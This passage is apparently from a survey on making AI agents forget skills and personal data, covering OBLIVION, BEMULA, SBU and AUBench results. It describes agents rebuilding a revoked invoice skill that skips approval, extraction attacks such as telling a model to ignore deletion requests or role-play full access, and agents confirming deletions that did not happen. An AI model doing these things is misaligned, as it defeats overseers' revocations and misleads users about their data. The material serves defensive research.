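A registry could notify every agent that had installed a withdrawn skill and have the agent's software disable it. That requires an update channel, the same feature that makes the Moltbook skill risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that skills be self-contained and that marketplace operators handle updates. The operator could then send out withdrawals too, though users would have to trust it to change their agents' stored knowledge.

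### Rebuilding a revoked skill from leftovers

Deleting the installed folder may still not be enough to withdraw a skill. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rebuild a revoked skill from what it leaves behind, and compares the problem to uninstalling a phone app that leaves files and permissions on the device.

Suppose a company revokes a skill for paying invoices because the skill skips an approval step, but the transcript of an earlier session still lists every step the skill took. When a user later asks for a faster way to handle invoices, the agent finds the transcript, summarises the steps, writes a new script and saves it as a skill. The agent has restored the revoked skill, although nobody planted a document or asked for the old skill.

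Shan and colleagues describe each case as a sequence:

$$w = (s,\ t_1, \dots, t_m,\ k,\ e)$$

The leftover source $s$ is the transcript in this example. The steps $t_1, \dots, t_m$ transform it, first into a summary and then into a script. The sink $k$ is where the result becomes lasting or usable, such as the list of installed skills. The observable effect $e$ is that the agent can again pay invoices without approval. Reading an old transcript is usually harmless, so a defence that judges each step separately may detect nothing until the last one.

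### Removing the leftovers and guarding what remains

The defence, also called OBLIVION, has two parts. The first removes traces of the skill from six places together, which the paper calls surfaces: the skill registry, memory entries that the agent finds by similarity search, files, transcripts, schemas (descriptions of how to call a tool), and a gate on the agent's behaviour. The paper describes the gate as a placeholder.

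The software first finds the traces on each surface and prepares to delete them or replace them with a marker. If any of these preparations fails, the software undoes the others so that it doesn't leave the skill half deleted. If all succeed, it carries out the deletions and logs each one. If something fails at this stage, the log still shows what the software removed.

The second part is a guard for leftovers that the search missed. When the agent reads something that came from a revoked skill, the guard labels it and passes the label on to anything the agent makes from it. In the invoice example, the summary and the new script would both inherit the transcript's label. The agent can still read and summarise labelled material. The guard blocks a step, or flags it and lets it continue, only when the agent is about to save the material, register it as a tool or use it to take an action.

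The main test had 88 cases in which an agent could rebuild a revoked skill and 72 harmless cases. The researchers fixed all the rules beforehand. They compared the guard with an earlier version that used static rules.

| Defence | Skills rebuilt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 of 88 | 1.000 |
| Static rules | 66 of 88 | 0.750 |
| OBLIVION | 10 of 88 | 0.114 |

In a separate sandbox with 30 attacks modelled on earlier research, the share fell from 1.0 to 0.2, so six attacks still succeeded. The first row of the table shows that agents can rebuild revoked skills, but not how often they do so in practice, because the researchers built each case around a leftover and an expected route from it to a working skill.

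The improvement also depends on how the scoring treats flags. If the published rates are shares of all cases, the static rules blocked 13 cases and flagged nine, which adds up to the 22 attacks they reportedly stopped. In the sandbox, OBLIVION blocked no cases and flagged 24, and the paper reports that it stopped 24 attacks. These matches suggest that the scoring counts a flagged attack as a failed one, although the paper says that flagged steps go ahead.

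If that is how the scoring works, OBLIVION blocked at most 13 of the 88 attacks in the main test. A company would have to block the steps that OBLIVION only flags to get anything like the published protection. Shan and colleagues warn that flags are not evidence of enforcement in a real product. Blocking every flagged step could also stop legitimate work, because the guard flags patterns that also occur in harmless tasks.

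### What removal costs

With OBLIVION, the agent passed all 64 of the main test's utility tasks. In another set of 128 cases, where harmless work was harder to tell from rebuilding a revoked skill, the agent passed 84.4% without a defence, 74.2% with OBLIVION, and only 18.8% with a more aggressive combination of removal and guarding. Old transcripts and archives contain a lot that an agent legitimately needs, and a curator who deletes everything connected with a revoked skill can lose most of it.

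Three rival defences had different weaknesses, and their results varied between tests. Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped every attack in both the main test and the sandbox. It failed all 64 utility tasks in the main test but only three of 10 in the sandbox. ClawGuard, which checks actions such as tool calls and registry updates, passed every utility task in the main test but let 45.5% of the attacks succeed. In the sandbox, it stopped every attack and failed one utility task. Because the results vary this much, a company can't tell from either test which defence would work best on its own agents.

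None of the reported comparisons tests the six-surface removal by itself, so its contribution is unknown. The registries, tools and outside actions were simulated. The researchers also used 1,904 calls to DeepSeek, a language model, to write the agent's responses, which fixed programs then scored. This is a reasonable way to compare defences, but the agents never worked in a live company system, where someone would first have to find every place that holds a copy.

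The guard can also trace only what it has labelled. If a colleague's agent turned the revoked skill into a lesson and put it in a shared store without its provenance, the lesson would arrive unlabelled. The model may also recreate the skill without using anything left over from it, which gives the guard nothing to trace. GPT-4 wrote Voyager's programs again after losing the library, and a model that already knows how to pay an invoice can write the same script from its weights.

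## BEMULA: asking a memory system to delete something

A company that revokes a skill knows which folder to delete, but most people who want an agent to forget something will say so in a chat and leave the agent to work out which entries they mean. In Europe such a request can have legal force, because *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people, on certain grounds, "the right to obtain from the controller the erasure" of their personal data.

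*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie et al., October 2026) presents BEMULA, a benchmark that tests how well memory systems comply when a user asks them in ordinary words to delete something. The system has to act on the request by itself, since nobody presses a delete button or sends the store a command.

### The conversations and the requests

The researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, invent 50 people with about 60 facts each, such as an address, an employer or a past surgery. Language models then acted out a conversation between each person and an assistant about everyday matters like travel or money, in which the person mentioned some of these facts. The 50 conversations range from 96 to 3,500 turns and together contain 135 requests to forget something, which fall into six types.

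| Type | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 32 | Forget a medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Compositional | 23 | Forget both a study plan and a favourite cycling trail |
| Semantic | 26 | Delete all financial information |
| Inferential | 13 | Delete an inference about how long the user has lived in their home |
| Temporal | 20 | Keep nothing from around June 2024 |
| Replacement | 21 | Forget a taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants and remember only Italian ones |

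In the script, the assistant always confirms that the information is gone, even if it is still in the store. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that real models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it.

### Forgetting or never having known

Suppose a user mentions an address in March, in May asks the agent to forget it, and in June asks for it. If the agent replies that it doesn't know, it may have deleted the address or never stored it, so a system that stored nothing would give the right reply every time.

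Each conversation therefore has a control version, which replaces the request and the confirmation with small talk of about the same length and is otherwise identical. The memory system reads one version and answers questions about it, then does the same with the other version, starting from an empty store. It generally gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact after reading the control version.

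This comparison makes a large difference for a system with a poor memory. LangMem, running on the small open model Qwen3-32B, recalled only 21.9% of the facts after the control conversations. Without the comparison, the facts it failed to recall could have looked like facts it had deleted on request. Its score for forgetting, which takes the comparison into account, was 14.7%.

The benchmark has 1,742 questions in five groups. Retention questions ask for the facts after the control version, and efficacy questions ask for the same facts after the request. Preservation questions cover facts that nobody asked to delete. For the relearning questions, the user first states a new fact of the same kind as the deleted one, such as a different degree course, and the system has to remember it.

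The 1,030 questions in the largest group are attacks. If the deleted fact is that David studied applied mathematics, in one attack the user says that a form requires his undergraduate subject. In others, the user asks whether his subject was mathematics, tells the model to ignore earlier deletion requests, has it play an assistant with full access to his records, or asks it to piece the answer together from other notes.

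### The score

BEMULA combines four of the resulting percentages:

$$\text{Score} = \sqrt{FE \times AR} \times \sqrt{PR \times RLA}$$

$FE$ is forgetting efficacy, $AR$ is robustness against the attacks, $PR$ is preservation and $RLA$ is relearning accuracy. Each square root is a geometric mean, a kind of average that is zero if either number is zero.

One of the tested set-ups, Full Context, has no store and keeps the whole conversation in the model's context. With GPT-5.6-Luna it scored 26.8 for efficacy, 27.6 for robustness, 73.3 for preservation and 98.2 for relearning:

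$$\sqrt{0.268 \times 0.276} \times \sqrt{0.733 \times 0.982} = 0.272 \times 0.848 = 0.231$$

That is a score of 23.1, whereas the ordinary average of the four numbers is 56.5. An ordinary average would be far too generous, because a system that ignored every request could average 50 by getting zero for efficacy and robustness and 100 for the other two. BEMULA gives that system zero, and also gives zero to a system that wipes its entire store.

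### Almost nothing passed

The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Luna, in per cent. Naive RAG simply stores conversation turns and searches them by similarity. The five systems below it are published memory designs.

| System | Retention | Efficacy | Robustness | Preservation | Relearning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Context | 84.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 23.1 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 | 14.7 | 12.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 9.5 |
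| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 4.9 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 88.0 | 80.7 | 15.1 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 82.7 | 90.4 | 15.0 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 59.3 | 88.6 | 20.7 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 78.9 | 12.4 |

The systems that remembered best were mostly among the worst at forgetting. LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score across all models, 31.0, but was statistically tied with Full Context on the same model.

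Xie and colleagues also counted how many requests a system handled without a single mistake. No system did so for more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and 16 of the 19 combinations of system and model did so for none. This measure is very strict because a request about one fact usually involves 11 questions. A system that got each question right 90% of the time would pass only about 31% of such requests, if its mistakes were independent. The separate percentages are a better guide to how the systems behave, but they are also poor.

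The paper says that LangMem with DeepSeek, which scored 35.7% for robustness, still leaked the fact in roughly two thirds of attacks. But an attack that failed in the control version also gets no credit under the formula, so some of the attacks counted as leaks may have revealed nothing in either version.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded all the answers, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98, so grading errors are unlikely to explain such low scores. It is less clear how far the results apply to real users, because the conversations are synthetic and come from a single process, which checked that every request made the wish to delete unmistakable. Real people may be vaguer, which would give a system even less information to act on. BEMULA also covers only conversation, but an agent that uses tools could leave the same address in a log file or with an outside service.

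### What each system does with a request

For most of the systems, the request changes nothing already in the store. Naive RAG can't remove anything, so it saves the request as another turn alongside the fact the user wanted deleted. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a request can affect only the notes from its own stretch. LightMem adds entries during the conversation but leaves updating and merging to an offline process, which comes too late to act on the request. The results don't show whether that process would delete the fact.

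After each turn, Mem0 uses a language model to compare the new information with similar entries and add, update or delete entries as needed. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) describes its deletion as a response to contradictions. If a user reports moving to Leeds, the new address conflicts with the old one, which can trigger deletion. "Please forget my address" contradicts nothing, because the stored address is still correct. This would explain why Mem0 with GPT-5.6-Luna scored zero on requests to forget a single fact.

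A-MEM can't delete either, but it can rewrite related notes when a new one arrives, and a request to delete a fact sometimes causes it to overwrite that fact. Its efficacy with GPT-5.6-Luna was 46.2% for single facts and 52.0% for compositional requests, the best of any memory system on that model.

Systems asked to replace a stored value often kept the old value alongside the new one. On the two stronger models, every system still scored at least 61.9% when asked for the new value. But if a user's favourite food changes from Thai to Italian, an agent that stores both entries may answer "Italian" when asked for the favourite and still confirm, if someone asks, that the user likes Thai. No system scored above 30.5% for robustness on replacement requests.

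LangMem is the only system that can delete entries during a conversation, and the researchers had to switch this feature on. It can delete only the notes it has retrieved for the current part of the conversation. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it also deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including the user's street address. Deletion doesn't fully explain its poor preservation score, because LangMem recalled only half of the target facts even when nobody had asked it to forget anything. With DeepSeek, it recalled 92.0%, forgot 40.6% and preserved 74.0%, so the choice of model matters as much as the design.

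Longer conversations made LangMem's deletion less effective. Its efficacy with GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 66.7% in the shortest fifth of the conversations to 21.9% in the longest. People who have used an agent for years would have much larger memory stores than any in the test.

Full Context has no store to edit, so the model can only follow the instruction to keep quiet. Telling the model to disregard that instruction often worked, and Full Context's robustness against this attack was 9.7% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Full Context can also make a model withhold too much. With DeepSeek, 66 of the 81 preservation failures were blanket replies that it did not have the information.

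### Sending the store a command

Yang used 1,000 simple cases to test whether deletion works when software tells the store exactly what to remove. To pass, a store had to keep the old information out of its top ten search results and still return whatever it was supposed to keep. Mem0 passed 88.8% of cases, the store used by LangMem 99.5%, and Yang's own store, Lethe, 99.3%. So the stores can usually delete on command, and BEMULA mainly shows that the step from a user's sentence to that command is missing.

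Choosing the right entries to delete is still hard in awkward cases, such as deleting everything about alice@x but nothing about alice.smith@x. The same stores passed between 63% and 68% of 385 such cases. When a language model chose the entries, the rate for LangMem's store and Lethe rose to about 92% or 93%. The gains were smaller on 77 cases that outsiders wrote, at 12 and 18 points, and a developer should probably expect gains closer to these.

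A store can also pass Yang's test while keeping a copy of the deleted memory elsewhere. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. Deleted rows can also remain in backups and in unused parts of a database file.

Commercial products let users delete memories and chats. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, created accounts for two invented people, shared their details in chats with five products, deleted everything and then asked for those details. In the main version of the test, direct questions recovered deleted details 26.7% of the time from ChatGPT, 23.8% from Copilot, 13.4% from Replika, 0.6% from Claude and never from Gemini. These figures are rough. In another version, phrases such as "remember this" in the chats made Copilot store more, yet its rate after deletion was only 1.9%. The researchers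 chose unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely, but guesses are harder to rule out for details such as relationship status.

### Facts that follow from other facts

An inferential request concerns something the user never said. In BEMULA's example, the user wants the agent to delete its inference about how long they have lived in their current home. Suppose the store holds two entries, "The user lives in Mill Lane" and "The user moved to Mill Lane in May 2022". Neither entry gives the length of time, but anyone who reads both in October 2026 can work out that it is about four years and five months.

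To forget the inference, the agent must either delete at least one of these entries, which the user may still want, or keep both and decline to combine them. BEMULA accepts either solution but has only 13 such requests, too few to rank the systems.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *MemCut*, with 456 secrets in long fictional conversations. In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages mention the hiring, the firm's owner, her husband and his job. Each is ordinary office or social news, but together they reveal the secret.

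Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret and $X$ the messages that the software deletes. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the collection of all the smallest combinations of other messages that imply the secret. The agent has forgotten the secret if

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The software must delete every message that states the secret and at least one message from every combination that implies it. If a contract and a company filing together imply the secret, and so do the contract and a tax form, deleting the contract is enough, but deleting only the filing would leave the contract and the tax form. In MemCut, deleting an average of three well-chosen messages, in addition to the direct statements, would be enough.

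The table shows how often, in per cent, a model could still identify the secret from four options when LightMem ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For the last column, the researchers gave the model all the surviving entries related to the secret, so the result didn't depend on LightMem's search.

| What the software deleted | With LightMem's own search | Given the surviving entries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the messages stating the secret | 66.0 | 88.8 |
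| Also the ten messages that ranked highest in a search for the request | 34.6 | 55.0 |
| Also ten messages that a model chose from the top 20 | 23.0 | 41.9 |

Ten extra deletions would have been more than enough to protect any of the secrets, but the software often deleted the wrong messages. The revealing messages may share the request's names but little of its wording, so a similarity search can miss them. For the secret about the finance chief's wife, the revealing messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in another system's search. Only two were in the top 20, and deleting both didn't help because other messages supplied the same links.

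Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote every trail of clues, so their results don't show how often real conversations contain one. The results in the last column are also for a reader given exactly the right entries. An agent that can search its store repeatedly might find them by itself, but the test did not measure this.

Topic-based curation has the same difficulty. Suppose four notes each describe a routine laboratory technique, and the four together are enough to work out a hazardous procedure. The curator would have to recognise that combination among thousands of notes, or delete routine techniques that many harmless tasks need.

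### A user's address and a hazardous topic

Removing a hazardous topic from a memory store is harder than removing an address, even when the entries state the dangerous facts openly. A user who wants an address forgotten can say what it is, so the software can search for it, and anyone can check the result by asking where the user lives. A developer who wants to remove everything about nerve agents can name only the subject, because nobody has a list of the entries on it. A curator also can't write an efficacy question for an entry that nobody has noticed, because the question has to ask about a known fact.

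BEMULA's semantic requests come closest to removing a hazardous topic, and they were among the hardest. Only LangMem and Full Context ever scored above 30% for efficacy on these and the temporal requests. Removing a hazardous topic is still much harder. The financial category in the example contained four facts, and the process that invented the person had labelled each fact with its category, whereas a lesson about lowering the temperature and repeating a step has no such label.

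People may also differ in whether they want a deletion to succeed. A user who asks an agent to forget an address wants it to, and will probably complain if the address turns up again. Somebody who collects hazardous instructions wants to keep them, and can save them again after each deletion.

Clearing the memory store and its copies can be enough to make an agent forget a user's address, because most users' addresses were never in the training data. Information about a hazardous topic may remain in the model's weights even after the store and its copies are cleared.

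## Removing a fact from weights and memory together

Suppose a clinic trains an agent's model on its patient notes and also keeps the notes in the agent's memory store. One note says that a patient called Priya takes lithium, so the fact is in both the weights and the store. Priya asks the clinic to remove it. If the clinic deletes only the stored note, the model can still state the fact from its weights. If it removes the fact only from the weights, the software can fetch the note and put it back in the context. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this return of deleted information backflow.

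### How deleted information returns

In the simplest case, the model answers from an entry left in memory. The clinic has removed the fact from the weights, but a summary of Priya's last appointment still mentions lithium, and the model repeats it. *UnUnlearning* (2024) warned that text in the context can undo even exact unlearning, much as it undid filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

Information can also move from the weights into the store. The clinic deletes every entry about lithium but does not change the weights. A doctor asks what Priya takes, the model answers from its weights, and the software saves the conversation. The new entry has a new date and identifier, so nothing connects it to the deleted note.

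Later training can copy a fact from the store into the weights. If the clinic copies its store into a training set in May, removes the fact about the lithium from both the store and the weights in June, and trains on the May copy in July, the model learns the fact again. ChatGPT's memories can also enter the weights this way if the user's settings allow training on them.

### Clearing the store first

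Wang and colleagues' method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU, February 2026), cleans the store and then the weights. It relies on a dependency graph that links each entry to the summaries, reflections and other entries derived from it.

The software first adds the identifiers of the unwanted entries to a blocklist. Every later search drops any result on this list, so it fetches two or three times as many candidates as it needs to have enough left. The blocklist keeps the entries out of the context while the software deletes them, which takes longer.

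Next, the software follows the arrows to everything derived from those entries. Each derived entry has a reference count, which falls by one for each source the software deletes. When the count reaches zero, the software removes the derived entry. Wang and colleagues define the count as the number of entries that depend on a given one, but their deletion rule makes sense only if the count is the number of remaining sources. The software marks affected reflections as outdated, deletes the original entries with their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index once the blocklist has more than 100 identifiers.

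The software changes the weights only after it has removed Priya's note from the store. If it trained the model while the note was still there, a search could put the note in the context during training, and the update might strengthen the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

The blocklist contains identifiers rather than facts, so if the model restates the fact from its weights, the new entry has an identifier that isn't on the list. SBU therefore depends on the second stage to prevent this kind of backflow. The graph also doesn't include copies outside the store, such as the clinic's May training set. The clinic would have to track those separately and remove Priya's note from them before training again.

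### Training the model to be uncertain

The second stage uses a forget set $D_F$ of questions about the unwanted material and a retain set $D_R$ of questions the model should still answer well. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F\, T^2\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{D_F}$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the retain set. For each question, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows as $p$ falls, so minimizing this term preserves the knowledge the model should keep.

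$L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ applies to the forget set. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model that has random weights and no training. Such a model has no reason to favour the right answer, so copying it makes the trained model uncertain. If $p_i$ is the trained model's probability for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the random model's, the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

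Suppose there are four possible answers and the random model gives each 25%. If the trained model gives the right answer 97% and the others 1% each, the difference is 1.22. If further training changes these to 40% and 20% each, the difference falls to 0.05, and it reaches zero when all four are at 25%.

The coefficient $\lambda_F$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to retaining. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes each model's probabilities more uniform. This weakens the training signal, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for that.

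The results depend heavily on these settings. Wang and colleagues tried 34 combinations on one set of questions. Values of $\lambda_F$ below 0.5 left accuracy on the forget set at 86%. Values of 3 or more cut it to 64%, but also cut accuracy on other questions to 66%. The best combination ($\lambda_F = 1.5$, $T = 2$) gave 68% on the forget set and 90% on the others.

An older method, gradient ascent, trains the model to give the right answer a lower probability. Wang and colleagues object that this tends to make a model give wrong answers confidently. In a clinic, an agent that confidently names the wrong drug could be more dangerous than one that answers "I don't know."

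### The medical experiments

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on II-Medical-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it a store of 2,000 entries, and the software retrieved five of them for each question. The agent had to forget either 100 or 1,000 questions from one of three medical question sets.

The table shows results for 100 professional medical exam questions from MedQA. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers. The last gives the score of an attack that uses the model's loss to infer whether the model was trained on a given question. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect attack would score 1.

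| Method | Forget set | New MedQA questions | Other medical questions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.3 | 91.0 | 87.3 | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.0 | 87.0 | 89.5 | 0.618 |
| SBU, store only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 0.621 |
| SBU, weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 0.583 |
| SBU, both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 0.552 |

Accuracy on the forget set fell by 16 points with no loss elsewhere. Changing the weights caused almost all of that drop. Clearing the store as well lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs, though it also made the attack less successful. With 1,000 questions from another dataset, MedMCQA, accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.0% to 71.3% and the attack score fell from 0.549 to 0.500.

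Accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting here. The original agent did no better on the forget set than on new questions, so its score gives no sign that it relied on having seen the forget set. An agent that had never seen those questions would presumably also get about 90% of them right. After SBU, the agent still got 73% of them right, but this was 19.5 points worse than on new questions, which suggests that it had learned to fail on particular questions.

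General medical knowledge is often enough to answer an exam question, but nobody could use it to work out what Priya takes. Wang and colleagues used public datasets without real patient identifiers, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well SBU would remove a private fact.

The store was easier to clean. In a short test in which the agent stored entries, used them, deleted some and then searched, its success rate at retrieving the deleted entries fell from 100% to 0%. But the main results tables don't report how often an agent writes a deleted fact back into its store, or what happens if the store later becomes training data. Wang and colleagues demonstrate backflow only in a case study in the supplement.

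The comparisons with rival methods also contain inconsistencies. The text says that negative preference optimization (NPO), another way of making unwanted answers less likely, reduced accuracy to 74.0% on the forget set and 41.7% on other medical questions, but the corresponding table lists 90.0% and 88.3%. Another table compares ways of cleaning the store after a request to forget 100 questions, but its figures for SBU are the same as those from the test with 1,000 questions.

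### A summary with two sources

The hardest entries to clean are those that combine wanted and unwanted information. Suppose the clinic's store contains these three:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| A | "Priya started taking lithium in March" |
| B | "Priya sleeps better since she moved to day shifts" |
| Summary of A and B | "Priya started lithium in March and sleeps better on day shifts" |

The clinic deletes A. Wang and colleagues' formal definition requires it to delete this set as well:

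$$\mathrm{Dep}(D_F) = \{\,v : m \leadsto v \ \text{ for some } m \in D_F\,\}$$

Here $D_F$ contains only A, and $m \leadsto v$ means that a path of arrows leads from $m$ to the derived entry $v$. Such a path leads from A to the summary, so the software deletes the summary, including the part about sleep.

The software they describe would instead keep the summary, with lithium still in it. The summary's reference count falls from two to one, because B still supports it, and the software removes only entries with a count of zero. The blocklist doesn't keep the summary out of searches, because it lists A and not the summary. Marking the summary "outdated" would help only if searches skipped marked entries, and Wang and colleagues guarantee only that searches skip entries on the blocklist.

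A reference count is suitable for an entry that contains nothing specific to any one source, such as the name of a doctor whom both A and B mention. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a link between two people or things as long as one remaining conversation supports it, but hides summaries affected by a deletion from search until the software has written new ones. The rule for links works for a request to delete a conversation, but not for a request to delete a fact. If Priya had mentioned lithium in two conversations and the clinic deleted one, her link to the drug would survive.

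To rewrite the summary, the clinic needs a complete record of the summary's sources and must still have the text of B. The model should write the new version from B alone, because it might copy the mention of lithium from the old one. Ohrimenko proposes regenerating summaries this way from their remaining sources. The software then has to replace the old summary's embedding and rewrite anything that drew on that summary. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that a rewritten entry may fail its checks, and that some entries have to wait until the software has repaired others.

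The model that writes the new summary may still have the fact in its weights. SBU makes this more likely because it cleans the store before the weights. The clinic could avoid the problem by withdrawing the old summary, training the model to remove the fact, and then having it write a new summary. It could also have the new summary written by a model that never trained on Priya's notes.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a method that deletes or rebuilds every summary that used a deleted record. The method removes the leftover information by design, because the benchmark has a complete record of sources and a fixed rule for making summaries. The paper therefore calls the result an idealised upper bound.

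In a real store, a new summary can pick up a detail from an older one without the store recording the connection. In one test for *Forget the Lineage*, a memory system made 967 derived entries from 2,795 turns of conversation, about one for every three turns. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how reliably deletions can be passed on to derived entries as an open question.

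### Three routes to an invented author

An agent with a search tool can also recover a deleted fact by looking it up. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) present AUBench, a benchmark from October that covers weights, memory and tools, in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* They count an agent as having forgotten something only if recovery stays below a set level for every route and permitted prompt, and the agent doesn't lose too much of its other ability. This standard is sensible because anyone who wants the fact will use whichever route works.

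AUBench builds on TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can learn about these people only from the dataset or from something supplied later. Lin and colleagues started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B trained on TOFU, then tried to make them forget ten authors, who account for 200 of the questions.

They used NPO, gradient difference (GD) and a method they call KL. GD and KL both make the unwanted answers less likely. GD also trains on the answers to keep, while KL keeps the model's probabilities on retained questions close to the original ones. SBU instead applies KL to the forget set and compares the model with a random one.

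The researchers then added a Mem0 store and a tool that searched a fixed collection of local pages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's F1 scores on the forget set and then on the retain set. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| What the agent can use | GD | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20.9, 32.0 | 16.8, 19.1 | 21.9, 24.7 |
| Weights and memory | 22.0, 52.6 | 30.1, 48.8 | 27.5, 51.6 |
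| Weights and search | 4.1, 5.3 | 14.9, 18.7 | 10.7, 15.1 |
| All three | 14.5, 45.3 | 36.9, 63.0 | 18.3, 52.8 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 43.6 on the forget set and 43.4 on the retain set. KL appears to be the most effective method when the model works alone but the least effective when it has memory and search. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to the deleted knowledge.

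### Did memory restore the deleted facts?

That conclusion requires the store to contain the facts, or at least something that helps the model recall them. But Lin and colleagues write in a note to their diagram of the experiment that the memory and the web pages contain "no record of the forget entity". Elsewhere they describe a collection of pages with records on all 200 authors and all 4,000 facts, which contradicts the note if both refer to the same pages.

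The scores suggest that the store contained little about the forgotten authors. With GD, adding memory raised Qwen's score by 20.6 points on the retain set but only 1.1 on the forget set, and Llama's by 21.0 and 1.2. If the store had covered all the authors equally well, the two scores should have risen by similar amounts for each model.

One printed example suggests the opposite. The question is about Raven Marais, an invented author whose mother was a zoologist. After NPO, Qwen left out the mother's job when it answered from its weights alone, but mentioned it when it had memory. The memory store may have contained the fact after all. Or the fact may have survived in the weights, and related entries in memory helped the model produce it. Wang and colleagues also count this second case as backflow.

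F1 can't settle the question because it measures only word overlap. If $n$ is the number of words the two answers share, and $a$ and $r$ are their lengths, then

$$F1 = \frac{2n}{a + r}$$

Suppose the reference is "her mother was a zoologist". The false answer "her mother was a lawyer" shares four of its five words with the reference and scores 80%, while the correct answer "she studied animals" shares none and scores zero. In the printed example, Qwen's answer from its weights described an upbringing absent from the reference and still scored 22.5%. The 16.8 under KL could therefore reflect almost no knowledge of the authors, and part of the rise to 30.1 could come from wording closer to the reference.

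KL had also damaged the model generally, cutting its score on the retain set from 43.4 to 19.1. Memory may have helped it write coherent answers about any author, including those it was supposed to forget. Lin and colleagues didn't run the original model with memory, so we can't tell how much memory would have improved an undamaged model. They describe a model trained only on the retained authors as the ideal comparison, but none of their results tables includes such a model.

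Search can't explain the further rise from 30.1 to 36.9 either. Under KL, the full agent used the search tool on only 0.5% of the forget-set questions (one out of 200). Merely offering the tool changes the prompt, which may have altered how the model answered.

When the agents had search but no memory, scores fell on both sets for every method and both models. Qwen often gave no answer, including for 58% of the forget-set questions under GD, so a low score there is evidence that the agent was malfunctioning rather than that it had successfully forgotten.

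AUBench's results show that testing the model alone can't predict how the full agent will score. To show that memory returned a deleted fact, AUBench would have to run each model with two stores that differ only in whether they contain the fact, and have a judge check the meaning of the answers.

### Recovering facts with tools

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, provide stronger evidence on tools because they also tested the original models with and without tools. They tried to remove facts about 100 famous people, then let the models search the web and a local database of biographies. The table shows the percentage of the reference answer that the models reproduced.

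| Model | Qwen-3-4B alone | With tools | Qwen-3-8B alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | 58.2 | 86.7 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| After NPO and training with tools | – | 47.5 | – | 33.8 |

NPO halved the larger model's score when the model worked alone, but with tools it scored almost as high as the original model. This score is also based on word overlap, but the comparison with the original model makes it much harder to attribute the recovery to better wording.

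The last row shows the researchers' remedy, a second stage of training with simulated tools. Another model scores each attempt. On forget questions, the agent gets 1 point for a safe refusal, loses 0.5 for trying to find the answer, and loses 2 for revealing it. On other questions, it gains a point for a correct answer and loses one for an unnecessary refusal, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

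The training also worked when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones. The smaller model scored 46.7 with the extra training and 64.0 without it. But the trained model still used a tool on 58.4% of the forget questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still leak information when a tool returns something explicit or unlike what appeared in training.

This training changes what an agent does with a fact but doesn't remove the fact. The biographies are still in the database, where another agent can read them. The local database resembles a store that the agent can't write to, and Chen and colleagues didn't test a memory that the agent fills itself. They also assume that whoever deploys the model controls its prompts and tools but doesn't train its weights further.

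### Forgetting by instruction

Many companies run agents on models whose weights they can't change. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a method for such companies that deletes the relevant memories and then tells the agent how to behave. They argue that deletion alone is not enough because the agent could learn the information again by visiting the same place or repeating the same task.

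With this method, the owner describes what the agent should forget, which can be a single place or item, a sequence of actions, or a whole environment or type of task. A small model turns the description into detailed instructions. The researchers trained this model on instructions that had worked and others that had failed.

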